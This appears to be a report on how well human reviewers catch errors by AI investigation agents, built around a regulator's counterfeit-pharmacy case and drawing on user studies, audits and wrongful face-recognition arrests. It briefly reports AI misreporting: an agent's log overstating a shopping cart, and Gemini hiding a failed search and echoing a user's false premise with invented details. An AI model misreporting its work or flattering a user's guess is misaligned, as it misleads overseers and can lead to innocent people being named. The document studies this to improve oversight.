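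*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports a pilot study in which 41 people had to decide which security threats on a list were real. The two groups with a language model's advice correctly identified 8.1 and 9.4 threats on average, compared with 6.0 and 7.4 in the two groups without it. The advice didn't make them more precise, because it also made them more likely to accept threats that weren't real. All 21 people who received advice took the first answer the model gave them. Only two of the 21 had hands-on experience in security, so the result is better evidence about trainees than about analysts.

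### Checking a web agent's answers

The best match for the regulator's agent is one that browses the web to answer a question. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking such an agent, Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

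Another participant had the agent order a pizza. The agent's log recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. An analyst could make the same mistake when reading a source trail that the agent wrote.

In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct, using one of three summaries. They caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written explanation that linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. They spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the checklist, seven with the flowchart and five with the explanation. Each summary came with its own set of questions, so the checklist may have had easier ones.

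Many participants who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is worrying for the shop case, because a competent investigator would also search the domain record, then the accounts, then the company register.

The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They had the agent's ordinary log for four answers and a redesigned display for the other four. The display listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the evidence, and put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had met. Participants could also use the web freely.

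Accuracy was 73 per cent with the log and 77 per cent with the new display, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display. The difference in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two with the log and none with the new display.

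Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271. But the display also raised participants' confidence when they missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. That was higher than their confidence when they caught one (4.2).

The researchers suspect that the green ticks misled analysts. The display put a tick beside a requirement whenever the agent recorded that it had met it, even if the agent was wrong. A regulator that adds a "source checked" badge to its reports should at least make sure that something other than the agent checked the source.

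### Where the checking went wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people who missed a coding agent's errors had failed to check or had checked the wrong thing. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that an automatic test exposed, and in two it had a silent defect, which the test missed. The researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions.

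Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Almost no one relied on the automatic test alone. The table below shows how far the checking got in each case and gives an equivalent from the shop investigation.

| How far the checking got | Number of defects | Equivalent in the shop case |
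|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required test | 6 | Sees that the report has four citations |
| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 | Asks the agent whether it is sure about the director |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 | Checks when the company was founded |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 | Sees two companies in the search results and moves on |
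| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 | Doubts the match but leaves the name in the report |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | Cuts the claim back to what the records support |

The largest group of failures involves general checks. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

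A good check would come out differently if the claim were false. Looking up the English company in the register doesn't test whether it runs the shop, because the company exists either way. If the shop's terms include a company number, comparing that number with the register would be a good check.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect after they found it, so the difference alone is not enough reason to tell analysts to spend longer on each case.

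Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the results suggest that the regulator should choose reviewers who know company registers well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

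The regulator would also find it hard to tell from the outside which reviewers are paying attention. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' gaze with glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch, but none of these measures reliably indicated whether a participant would catch a defect. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, but mainly when the researchers compared the same person's ratings across tasks.

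This is also a reason to be cautious about surveys of how people check citations. *GhostCite* (2026) includes one with 94 usable responses from researchers. The team discarded another three because the respondents said they both copied references without checking them and meticulously verified every field.

### Doctors and teaching experts

Experts in more distant fields do no better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

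In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the sound assessments.

Neither task is much like an investigation, and a doctor may have less time to check a draft message than an analyst has to check an accusation. Still, the results are similar to those of the web and coding studies, which makes it less likely that those studies simply recruited careless people.

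### Why a better agent may be harder to review

If checking a claim takes a minute and correcting a false one takes the office 50 minutes, checking every claim saves time only if more than one in 50 is false. An analyst who stopped checking an agent with an error rate of 1 per cent would therefore save the office time, but this calculation leaves out the harm to anyone the office wrongly names.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this kind of trade-off on an AI model that reviewed figures taken from company accounts. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs in the prompt broke even. It missed errors because it didn't look. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. People may miss errors even when they look. In the coding study, participants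 produced evidence of a defect in 35 cases and misread it in 5 of them.

If analysts do respond this way, a better agent may not lead to more accurate reports. Suppose one agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims and its reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. A better agent makes only 20 errors in the same number of claims, but its reviewer has stopped checking, so all 20 get through. The office saves review time, but its reports contain as many false claims as before.

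Even a reviewer who keeps looking may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have found this effect in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. After a long run of harmless bags, searchers tend to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. The effect may be weaker in an investigation, because choosing between two companies takes more reasoning than spotting a knife, but analysts also go through long runs in which nothing is wrong.

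Automation bias adds to the problem because people come to trust the machine. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely.

The coding study suggests this can happen quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it could easily be misleading. But it fits what an earlier interviewee told the researchers, that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", and a more accurate agent provides fewer such reminders.

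False alarms are another reason why reviewers might stop objecting. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 44 per cent of errors and rejected 10 per cent of sound work. If 200 of an agent's 1,000 claims are wrong, a reviewer with those rates makes 168 objections, 88 of them justified. If only 20 claims are wrong, she makes about 107 objections, about 9 of them justified. A reviewer who learns that about eleven in twelve of her objections were wrong will probably object less often.

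The remaining errors may also be harder to find. An agent that no longer invents register entries can still choose between two real companies on weak evidence, and an analyst won't discover that by opening the citation.

### What has helped reviewers

Feedback had the most encouraging result. Between the two halves of the coding study, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second. In the second half, more of their checks were relevant to the task and they were better at recognising what the results meant, though they didn't check more often.

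No comparison group continued without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. An analyst might become just as suspicious after a bad result, but it is unclear how long that would last. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so they got better at finding defects but not at judging when they had missed one.

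An office could provide such feedback through "reliance drills", which test whether someone can recognise mistakes in an AI's advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes them as a standard precaution. It discusses the benefits and risks of using drills with healthcare professionals but doesn't report a trial. If the effect of a visible failure fades as quickly as the coding study suggests, an annual drill would do little.

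Better displays have been less effective. The redesigned log in the web-agent study had links, highlighted evidence and a list of assumptions, but participants caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. They liked seeing the assumptions listed, and some participants in the earlier display study had used stated assumptions to find errors, so the list may be worth keeping.

None of these experiments tested whether people do better if they see the evidence before the agent's conclusion. This seems plausible, because someone who has already read that the director runs the shop may treat the company register as confirmation. If she saw the search results first, she would have to choose between two companies herself. But the redesigned log also seemed likely to help before it was tested, so this idea needs testing too.

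A similar idea is to have the analyst reach her own judgement first. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that data analysts often did this informally, forming an expectation of the result and then comparing it with the AI's output. Dissanayake and colleagues also cite experiments on "cognitive forcing", in which the software makes people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help. Such designs can reduce overreliance on AI.

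However, less reliance doesn't necessarily mean better detection. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything relies less on the agent, but she also rejects more of its correct claims. Much of the older research is therefore hard to apply. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments with warnings, disclaimers, highlighting and explanations, several of which measured whether people followed the AI's advice rather than whether they found its errors. People can also change their first judgement when the agent disagrees, as often happened in Anthropic's experiment.

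A second reviewer should catch some of the errors the first one misses, but probably fewer than if all errors were equally hard to catch. In the coding study, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. Suppose half of an agent's errors are as hard to catch as the defect in the hardest task, and half are as easy as the one in the easiest. One reviewer would catch about 42 per cent of the errors, and two working separately would catch about 55 per cent. If all the errors were equally hard and one reviewer still caught 42 per cent, two would catch about 66 per cent. A second reviewer helps least with the hard errors, because both reviewers would usually miss them.

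There is some evidence from automated reviewers that a varied group catches more errors than its best member. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI models and two commercial tools look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions. This suggests choosing a second reviewer whose background differs from the first's, such as an accountant to join a specialist in social media.

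Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also increase when two people check each claim. If each person wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound claims, and either can block a claim, together they would block about 19 per cent of sound claims. The office could instead reopen the sources when the two disagree, which takes longer but loses fewer sound claims.

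## Missed sources and wrong identities

The seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. An omission, such as the unopened Cypriot filings, leaves nothing in the report for a reviewer to check. A reviewer also can't tell from accurate citations that the director is the wrong man. The analyst has to look outside the report to catch either error.

### How an agent misses a source

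An agent can miss a source because of its search terms. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. Keyword searches led to 27 relevant papers, and following citations to and from those papers added another 96. The keywords had found only 22 per cent of the final collection, partly because many relevant papers don't use the phrase "threat intelligence" in their title or abstract. Similarly, an agent that searches for the shop's name will miss a customer's complaint that mentions only the tablets.

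An agent that opens only the first few search results depends on how the search engine ranks them. A company filing that nobody links to may be far down the list or missing from it.

An English query may also miss the Cypriot filings if they are in Greek. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human-rights organisation WITNESS, warns that chatbots' answers vary with phrasing, language and regional cues. They are also less reliable for places with little training data. Researchers may underestimate these problems because the social media studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed focus on English-language posts and Twitter.

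A register may charge for filings or block automated access, and the agent may then move on without them. Failure to access a record is no evidence that it doesn't exist, and even an empty search result is weak evidence if the agent misspelt the name.

An agent may not report that a search failed. The WITNESS staff describe asking Gemini, Google's model, to find earlier copies of a viral AI-generated video in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, shoplifts from a Target store. Gemini couldn't find the video or anything similar, but instead of saying so, it gave an answer full of irrelevant information. An investigator who knew the search had failed could have tried another tool. One example can't show how often this happens. A source trail would at least record the empty result, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

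The WITNESS staff also asked Gemini when a doctored photo of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, was taken. The photo had a false timestamp from October 2025, three months after the building burned down. Gemini used the shadows and street activity to support the false time, and did not mention the fire until the staff asked whether the photo showed the building as it looks now. An analyst would think to ask that only if she already suspected a problem.

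Even an agent that has all the evidence can overlook much of it. Vasan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 records of cyberattacks in which analysts had labelled the indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. The models separated these indicators from harmless activity better than fixed rules did, but found only a fraction of them.

### Stopping too soon

In one *CyberThreat-Eval* test, researchers gave each model the web addresses of 55 articles about security incidents and had it look for pages with additional information. GPT-4o processed an average of 6.2 pages per incident, including the original article, and 3.5 pages added something useful. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on the company's security data processed only 1.75 pages, so on average it opened less than one new page per incident. It also took about 16 minutes, compared with 8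 for the ordinary version, so the longer running time did not indicate a more thorough search.

The researchers suggest that the specially trained models searched less because they already knew more about the incidents, but they didn't test this. They also had no list of the pages a good search should find, so the test measures how many useful pages each model found but not how many it missed.

The benchmark's triage test does measure misses, because experts had already assessed its 488 articles. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 99 per cent of the relevant articles and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, accepted 91 per cent. The published rates imply that there were 99 relevant articles, of which GPT-4o missed one and o3-mini missed nine. But o3-mini also accepted fewer irrelevant articles, 136 compared with 175. An office that switched to o3-mini would quickly notice that it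 had 39 fewer irrelevant articles to read, but probably not that it was missing eight more relevant ones.

### Estimating what nobody found

If an analyst searches separately, without seeing the agent's results, the office can estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose the agent finds 80 relevant items, the analyst finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The agent found 40 of the analyst's 50 items, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of everything relevant, its 80 items imply a total of 100:

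N ≈ (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

Together they found 90 different items, so about ten are still missing.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen developed it in 1896 to count migrating fish, and Lincoln independently developed it in 1930 to count waterfowl. The paper applies it to people searching for relevant articles. In the example, the 95 per cent interval for the total is about 90 to 109, allowing only for chance.

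If the two lists are identical, the formula gives an estimate of zero missing items, although both searchers could have missed the same items. If the lists have nothing in common, the estimated total is infinite. An investigation with only four or five important records can easily produce either result, so the method works better for larger tasks, such as listing all the domains in a pharmacy network.

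The estimate also assumes the searches are independent, meaning that the agent is no more likely to find an item the analyst found than one the analyst missed. A shared search engine breaks this assumption, because both will tend to find the prominent pages and miss the obscure ones. If 200 relevant items exist but the engine covers only 100, the agent could still find 80 items and the analyst 50, with 40 in common. The formula would then give a total of 100, and the agent would appear to have found 80 per cent of the items when it had found 40 per cent.

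The analyst could avoid the shared engine by searching in Greek, going straight to the registers or following links from the records she already has. But if she deliberately looks where the agent didn't, the formula will overestimate the total. If only 10 of her 50 items were also on the agent's list, the estimate would be 400. Searching elsewhere is still the better way to find missing sources.

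With more than two searches, the office can also use the estimate to decide when to stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes how to estimate the number of relevant documents that every reviewer in a group has missed. The office could run several searches with different tools and continue while the estimate of missed items remained high. Running the same agent five times on the same search engine would be a poor substitute, because the runs would tend to miss the same items.

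The analyst can also sample what the agent left out. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) uses this method to estimate the share of relevant documents that a search found. In the shop case, the agent opened five of the forty sister sites. Suppose three of the five were useful. If the analyst opens ten of the other 35 at random and finds two useful ones, about seven of the 35 are probably useful, so the agent found three out of roughly ten. But a sample of ten is small. Even if seven of the 35 were useful, she would have about a 7 per cent chance of finding none.

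A sample of sister sites also can't include the Cypriot register, and none of these methods can show what is missing. The ten missing items in the first example could all be copies of old advertisements, or one of them could include the shop owner's name.

### Two clues or one copied clue

A missed source can leave the right person off the list of candidates. Even if the right person is on the list, identifying that person takes more evidence than most people would expect.

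Suppose that 10,000 people could be running the shop, all equally likely. A clue favours one of them 100 to 1 if it is certain to fit the real owner and fits only one in 100 of the others by chance. When the analyst finds someone who fits, about 100 other people fit too, so the probability that he is the owner is only about 1 per cent. A second, independent clue of the same strength rules out all but about one of those 100. The probability rises to about 50 per cent:

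Odds = (1 / 9,999) × 100 × 100 ≈ 1 to 1

A third such clue would bring it to about 99 per cent.

If the second clue copies the first, it doesn't rule anyone out, so the probability stays at about 1 per cent. The report would have two accurate citations in either case, so the analyst has to check where each piece of evidence came from as well as whether it supports the claim.

| Evidence against the director | What the analyst should ask | Possible problem |
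|---|---|---|
| He directs an English company with the name in the shop's terms | Which other companies have this name? | The Cypriot company fits as well |
| The contact page gives a London address | Who wrote the page? | The shop also wrote the terms, so both could belong to one cover story |
| His name resembles the display name on the account | How many candidates have a similar name? | If one in 20 does, the clue is worth 20 to 1 |
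| A forum post calls him the owner | How did the writer know? | The writer may have looked up the English company |

The forum post is the most misleading of these. A rival seller could read the shop's terms, find the English company in the register and post its director's name. The agent would then cite the register and the post as two sources, although the poster took the name from the register.

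The strength of a clue depends on how many other people it fits. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) examined this for hacking groups, which analysts often identify by their techniques. In public knowledge bases, only 52 groups (6.4 per cent) had a technique that was not listed for any other group. Adding techniques from published threat reports raised this to 119 groups (14.7 per cent). A combination of techniques may be more distinctive, but an agent that matches one common technique has learned little. In the shop case, the masked domain record is very weak evidence because many lawful businesses mask theirs too.

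An analyst can also create a false second clue herself. When WITNESS staff showed Gemini a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv and asked a neutral question, it identified the photo correctly. When they said they had read that the photo showed the Los Angeles fires, Gemini's answer repeated the claim and added invented details. If the analyst asks an agent to confirm that the director owns the shop, its answer may only repeat her own guess.

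### When sources agree

Agents may also give too much weight to agreement between sources. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) had language models classify network traffic based on the outputs of four detection tools. Zhang changed some of the outputs so that the faulty tools gave the same wrong answer. With one faulty tool, the two main models were right in 50 to 72 per cent of cases when they worked without step-by-step reasoning. With three faulty tools, no model was right in more than 13 per cent of cases, and the models adopted the shared wrong answer about half the time.

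When three tools were faulty, adding a check based on the raw traffic, which they couldn't alter, raised accuracy to between 84 and 88 per cent. The check had to be reliable, though, because when Zhang added errors to it, the system repeated them. These were small models, and larger ones may handle such conflicts better. But the remedy makes sense for the shop case too, where a bank's payment record would be stronger evidence than several web pages that may all have copied one another.

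Copying is common on social media, where OSINT agents do much of their collecting. In *OSINT*, Niu, Stillman and Kruspe (2025) studied tweets about the war in Ukraine from about 1,040 users in OSINT circles. Palmieri and colleagues repeat this paper's 9 per cent misinformation estimate, but their figure of 48 communities isn't in the paper.

The 9 per cent figure is much less certain than it sounds. Niu and colleagues ran the tweets through two existing classifiers and averaged their scores, where 0 means fake and 1 means real. They treated the 9.2 per cent of tweets that scored below 0.33 as fairly certain to be misinformation. Another 25.7 per cent scored in the middle range. They didn't fact-check any of the tweets, and one of the classifiers detects COVID-19 misinformation. They also say they removed links before the analysis, so the classifiers couldn't take linked sources into account.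 The true share could be much higher or lower, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

They also grouped users by who retweeted and mentioned whom, and found that tweets with low scores were more common in some clusters than in others. This finding relies on the same classifiers, but it is plausible. If it is right, five posts from one cluster may provide little more evidence than one post.

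### Naming the attacker

*CyberThreat-Eval* suggests that models are worse at explaining who carried out an attack than how it happened. Models wrote about both for 412 articles and were scored from 1 to 5. For accuracy, o3-mini scored 3.7 on the attacker and 4.6 on the cause. For source attribution, it scored 3.0 on the attacker and 4.4 on the cause. Its text about attackers still scored 4.8 for clarity, so a reader would have little warning that it was less accurate and less well sourced.

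The scores warrant some caution. GPT-4o assigned them, although the paper sometimes describes them as expert evaluations. Experts had checked its judgements on about 100 example articles, and the researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with the experts more than 95 per cent of the time. The published attacker scores for o3-mini and the specially trained GPT-4o also differ by no more than 0.001 on each of the six criteria. This near match could be a copying error, since the two models' scores for causes differ much more.

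The task was also easier than identifying an unknown attacker, because the models used the article and their general knowledge to describe attackers whom others had already identified. The regulator's agent has no article that names the shop's owner.

Two other papers tested attribution more directly. In *AURA* (2025), GPT-4o named the right group as its first choice in 63 per cent of cases and the right country in 87 per cent. In *CyLens* (2025), the same model named the right attacker in 40 per cent of cases, while a much smaller model built for threat intelligence reached 84 per cent. The tests used different material, so neither gives a general error rate for GPT-4o.

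All failures also count equally in an accuracy score. In one case from *CyLens*, OpenAI's o1 model referred to an "outside attacker" when the correct answer was Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. That answer is unhelpful, but it doesn't accuse anyone. A wrong name would count as the same failure and could do much more harm.

All of these models are now old, and there seem to be no comparable results for current ones. The pilot studies by Vasan and colleagues used much newer models, but none of their four tasks, which included finding indicators and removing personal information from reports, required a model to name an attacker.

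### Officers who accepted a face match

Like the analyst, a police officer who uses face recognition has to decide whether the software has suggested the right person. Several American forces have rules that treat a match only as a lead, but officers have still arrested the wrong people. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad matches.

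Software flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but the only other known investigative step was showing a photo line-up to the witness and his brother.

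The ACLU explains why a line-up may not independently confirm a match made by software. When the software returns the wrong person, that person looks like the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs to resemble him rather than the culprit, so the witness may pick him for the same reason the software did.

Angela Lipps's case involved a similar mistake. Facial recognition software linked her to a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, and the officer appears to have checked the match only against her social media accounts and driving-licence photo, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Those checks mostly reconfirmed that she looked like the woman in the video. Her bank records were independent evidence and showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but it was her lawyer who asked for them.

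A police officer in Reno explained away evidence that contradicted a facial recognition match. A casino's system had matched Jason Killinger to a man banned from the casino, but Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name. The officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the state's vehicle-licensing department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer phoned his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest and settle the question with fingerprints. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened. This is a clear example of automation bias, and consulting the supervisor didn't correct it.

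In the closest parallel to the shop case, police correctly identified the man in the photographs, but he was not the person who had sent them. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the case of Nick, a supermarket manager in Jacksonville. Someone on a dating app had sent sexual messages and two photographs to an officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Face recognition led police to Nick, but the sender had copied the photographs from the internet to impersonate him.

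The account's profile picture didn't match the photographs, and account records would have led police to another man, who had already pleaded guilty to a similar offence. The court documents show no other investigative work before the arrest. A judge approved the warrant and prosecutors took up the case, so several people reviewed the identification without adding any evidence. The director in the shop case could be wrongly identified in the same way, because anyone can open a social media account under a name like his.

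Large databases make such mistakes more likely. The Florida system contains about 40 million photographs. If a face resembles one in a million others closely enough to match, a search could return about 40 innocent people. Officers also need to know whether an error rate is a share of the faces scanned or of the alerts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, describes a trial in Western Australia in which police scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009 per cent of the faces scanned. Nearly 4 per cent of the alerts were wrong, which would matter more to an officer responding to one.

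We can't tell from these arrests how often officers accept a wrong match, because the matches they reject rarely make the news. But the arrests show that a rule against relying on a match alone isn't enough if nobody enforces it before the arrest. Courts may now enforce it afterwards. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on face recognition, even though the detective's department had a policy that matches were only leads. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

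The article in Eurasia Review proposes setting aside the software's suggestion and checking what independent evidence still connects the person to the offence. This test would work for OSINT agents too. In the shop case, only a similar name and an anonymous forum post would still connect the director to the social account.

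## How to measure whether oversight catches errors

Before the regulator relies on reviewers to stop a wrong name, it needs to know how often they do. It probably can't learn this from the figures it already keeps. Its case system can count how many of the agent's requests analysts approved, but an approval rate of 97 per cent could mean that the agent's requests are sound or that the analysts have stopped reading them.

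In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call approval by habit "approval fatigue". They warn of a feedback loop, because developers can train new models on people's responses. If an analyst approves a match to the wrong director without reading the request, a later agent may learn that the match was correct.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how auditors might test whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether the system has a stop button and whether staff know that people tend to trust AI too much. This costs little, but an office could pass without its analysts ever catching an error. An auditor could instead run an experiment to see whether overseers find the system's mistakes while using it, but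 this takes money and people who know how to run such studies. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. If 4 per cent of an agent's claims are false, a reviewer who approves everything is right 96 per cent of the time without catching any errors.

### One thousand claims

Take a reviewer who reads 1,000 claims, 40 of them false. She finds 60 per cent of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones. (The 4 per cent is the fabrication rate from Allam's thesis and serves here only as a convenient number.)

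| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| True claims | 912 | 48 | 960 |
| Total | 928 | 72 | 1,000 |

After her review, 16 of the 928 accepted claims (1.7 per cent) are still false. She also rejected 48 true claims, which made up two-thirds of her objections. Her accuracy is 93.6 per cent, so an office that ranked reviewers by accuracy would place her below the one who approves everything.

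The same calculation works for any reviewer. Let *e* be the share of claims that are false, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-rejection rate. The false claims that she accepts make up *e*(1 − *D*) of the total, and the true claims that she accepts make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *F*). The residual error rate is the false share of everything accepted:

Residual error rate = e(1 − D) / [e(1 − D) + (1 − e)(1 − F)] = 0.016 / 0.928 ≈ 1.7%

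If *D* equals *F*, the residual error rate is *e*, because rejecting claims at random leaves the same proportion of false ones. The threat hunters who judged fake reports did slightly worse than random rejection would.

The residual error rate also depends on the agent. If the agent got 20 per cent of its claims wrong, the same reviewer would leave 9.5 per cent of the accepted claims false. An office that reports only its residual error rate may therefore be crediting its reviewers with the agent's accuracy.

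None of these rates measures how much harm an error does. The 16 remaining false claims could all be wrong founding years, or one could accuse an innocent man, and the 48 lost claims could include the one that would have cleared him. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and warns that overseers can introduce errors.

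### Skill and caution

A reviewer can raise her detection rate just by rejecting more of an agent's findings. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this from skill at spotting errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that each claim leaves the reviewer with some doubt. False claims cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap, because some true claims look odd and some false ones look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects every claim that causes more doubt than that. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she can tell false claims from true ones. It is the distance between the average doubt for each group, in standard deviations. The threshold reflects how cautious she is.

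d′ = z(D) − z(F) = 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. Someone who rejects claims at random has a d′ of 0. The threat hunters have a d′ of about −0.2, and the experts in *EduPanel* about 1.1. The reviewer in the example is therefore better than either group at telling correct claims from incorrect ones.

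Three reviewers with the same d′ of 1.9 can produce very different results from the same 1,000 claims.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | False claims accepted | True claims lost | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to reject | 33% | 1% | 27 | 10 | 2.7% |
| The example | 60% | 5% | 16 | 48 | 1.7% |
| Quick to reject | 85% | 20% | 6 | 192 | 0.8% |

If the office saw only detection rates, it might send the first reviewer for training. According to the theory, she can tell true claims from false ones as well as the others can, so the office only needs to ask her to object more readily. A reviewer with a d′ near zero needs better evidence or more knowledge, and telling that reviewer to be more careful would mostly make them reject more true claims.

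According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best threshold for objecting to a claim depends on how common errors are, how sensitive the reviewer is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Under these assumptions, the threshold used by the reviewer in the example is right if accepting a false claim is about six times as harmful as losing a true one. That ratio may be reasonable for the address of a warehouse, but it seems far too low for the claim that a particular man sells counterfeit heart tablets. The office should therefore have reviewers object more readily to claims about named people than to claims about addresses.

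The way an office presents an agent's work can also change how readily reviewers reject it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Each recommendation came with no explanation, a short account of the steps behind it, or one of two longer accounts that claimed careful checking. The models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors however long the account was. But in the model that reacted most strongly, the false rejection rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent as the accounts grew longer.

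The false rejections occurred partly because the models couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews reduced these rejections but didn't eliminate them. The reviewers were AI models that always had the contradicting evidence in front of them, and two of the five barely changed, so human analysts may well behave differently. The accounts were also the agent's own description of its work, whereas software records much of a good source trail. Still, the result is a good reason to measure false rejections when testing source trails, and to label each saved passage with the company it concerns.

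*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI advice. The AI's design can change how much evidence they want without changing their accuracy. That amount stayed close to its unaided level when the AI helped people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, which is mildly encouraging for a checkpoint that shows the English and Cypriot companies side by side.

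### When d′ misleads

The formula for d′ assumes that doubt varies as much among false claims as among true ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested this assumption on 31 airport screeners (*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). When they told the screeners to call bags suspicious more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction shouldn't have made anyone less skilled. A likely reason is that some weapons are much harder to spot than others, so the doubt they cause varies widely. An agent's errors also vary in how hard they are to spot.

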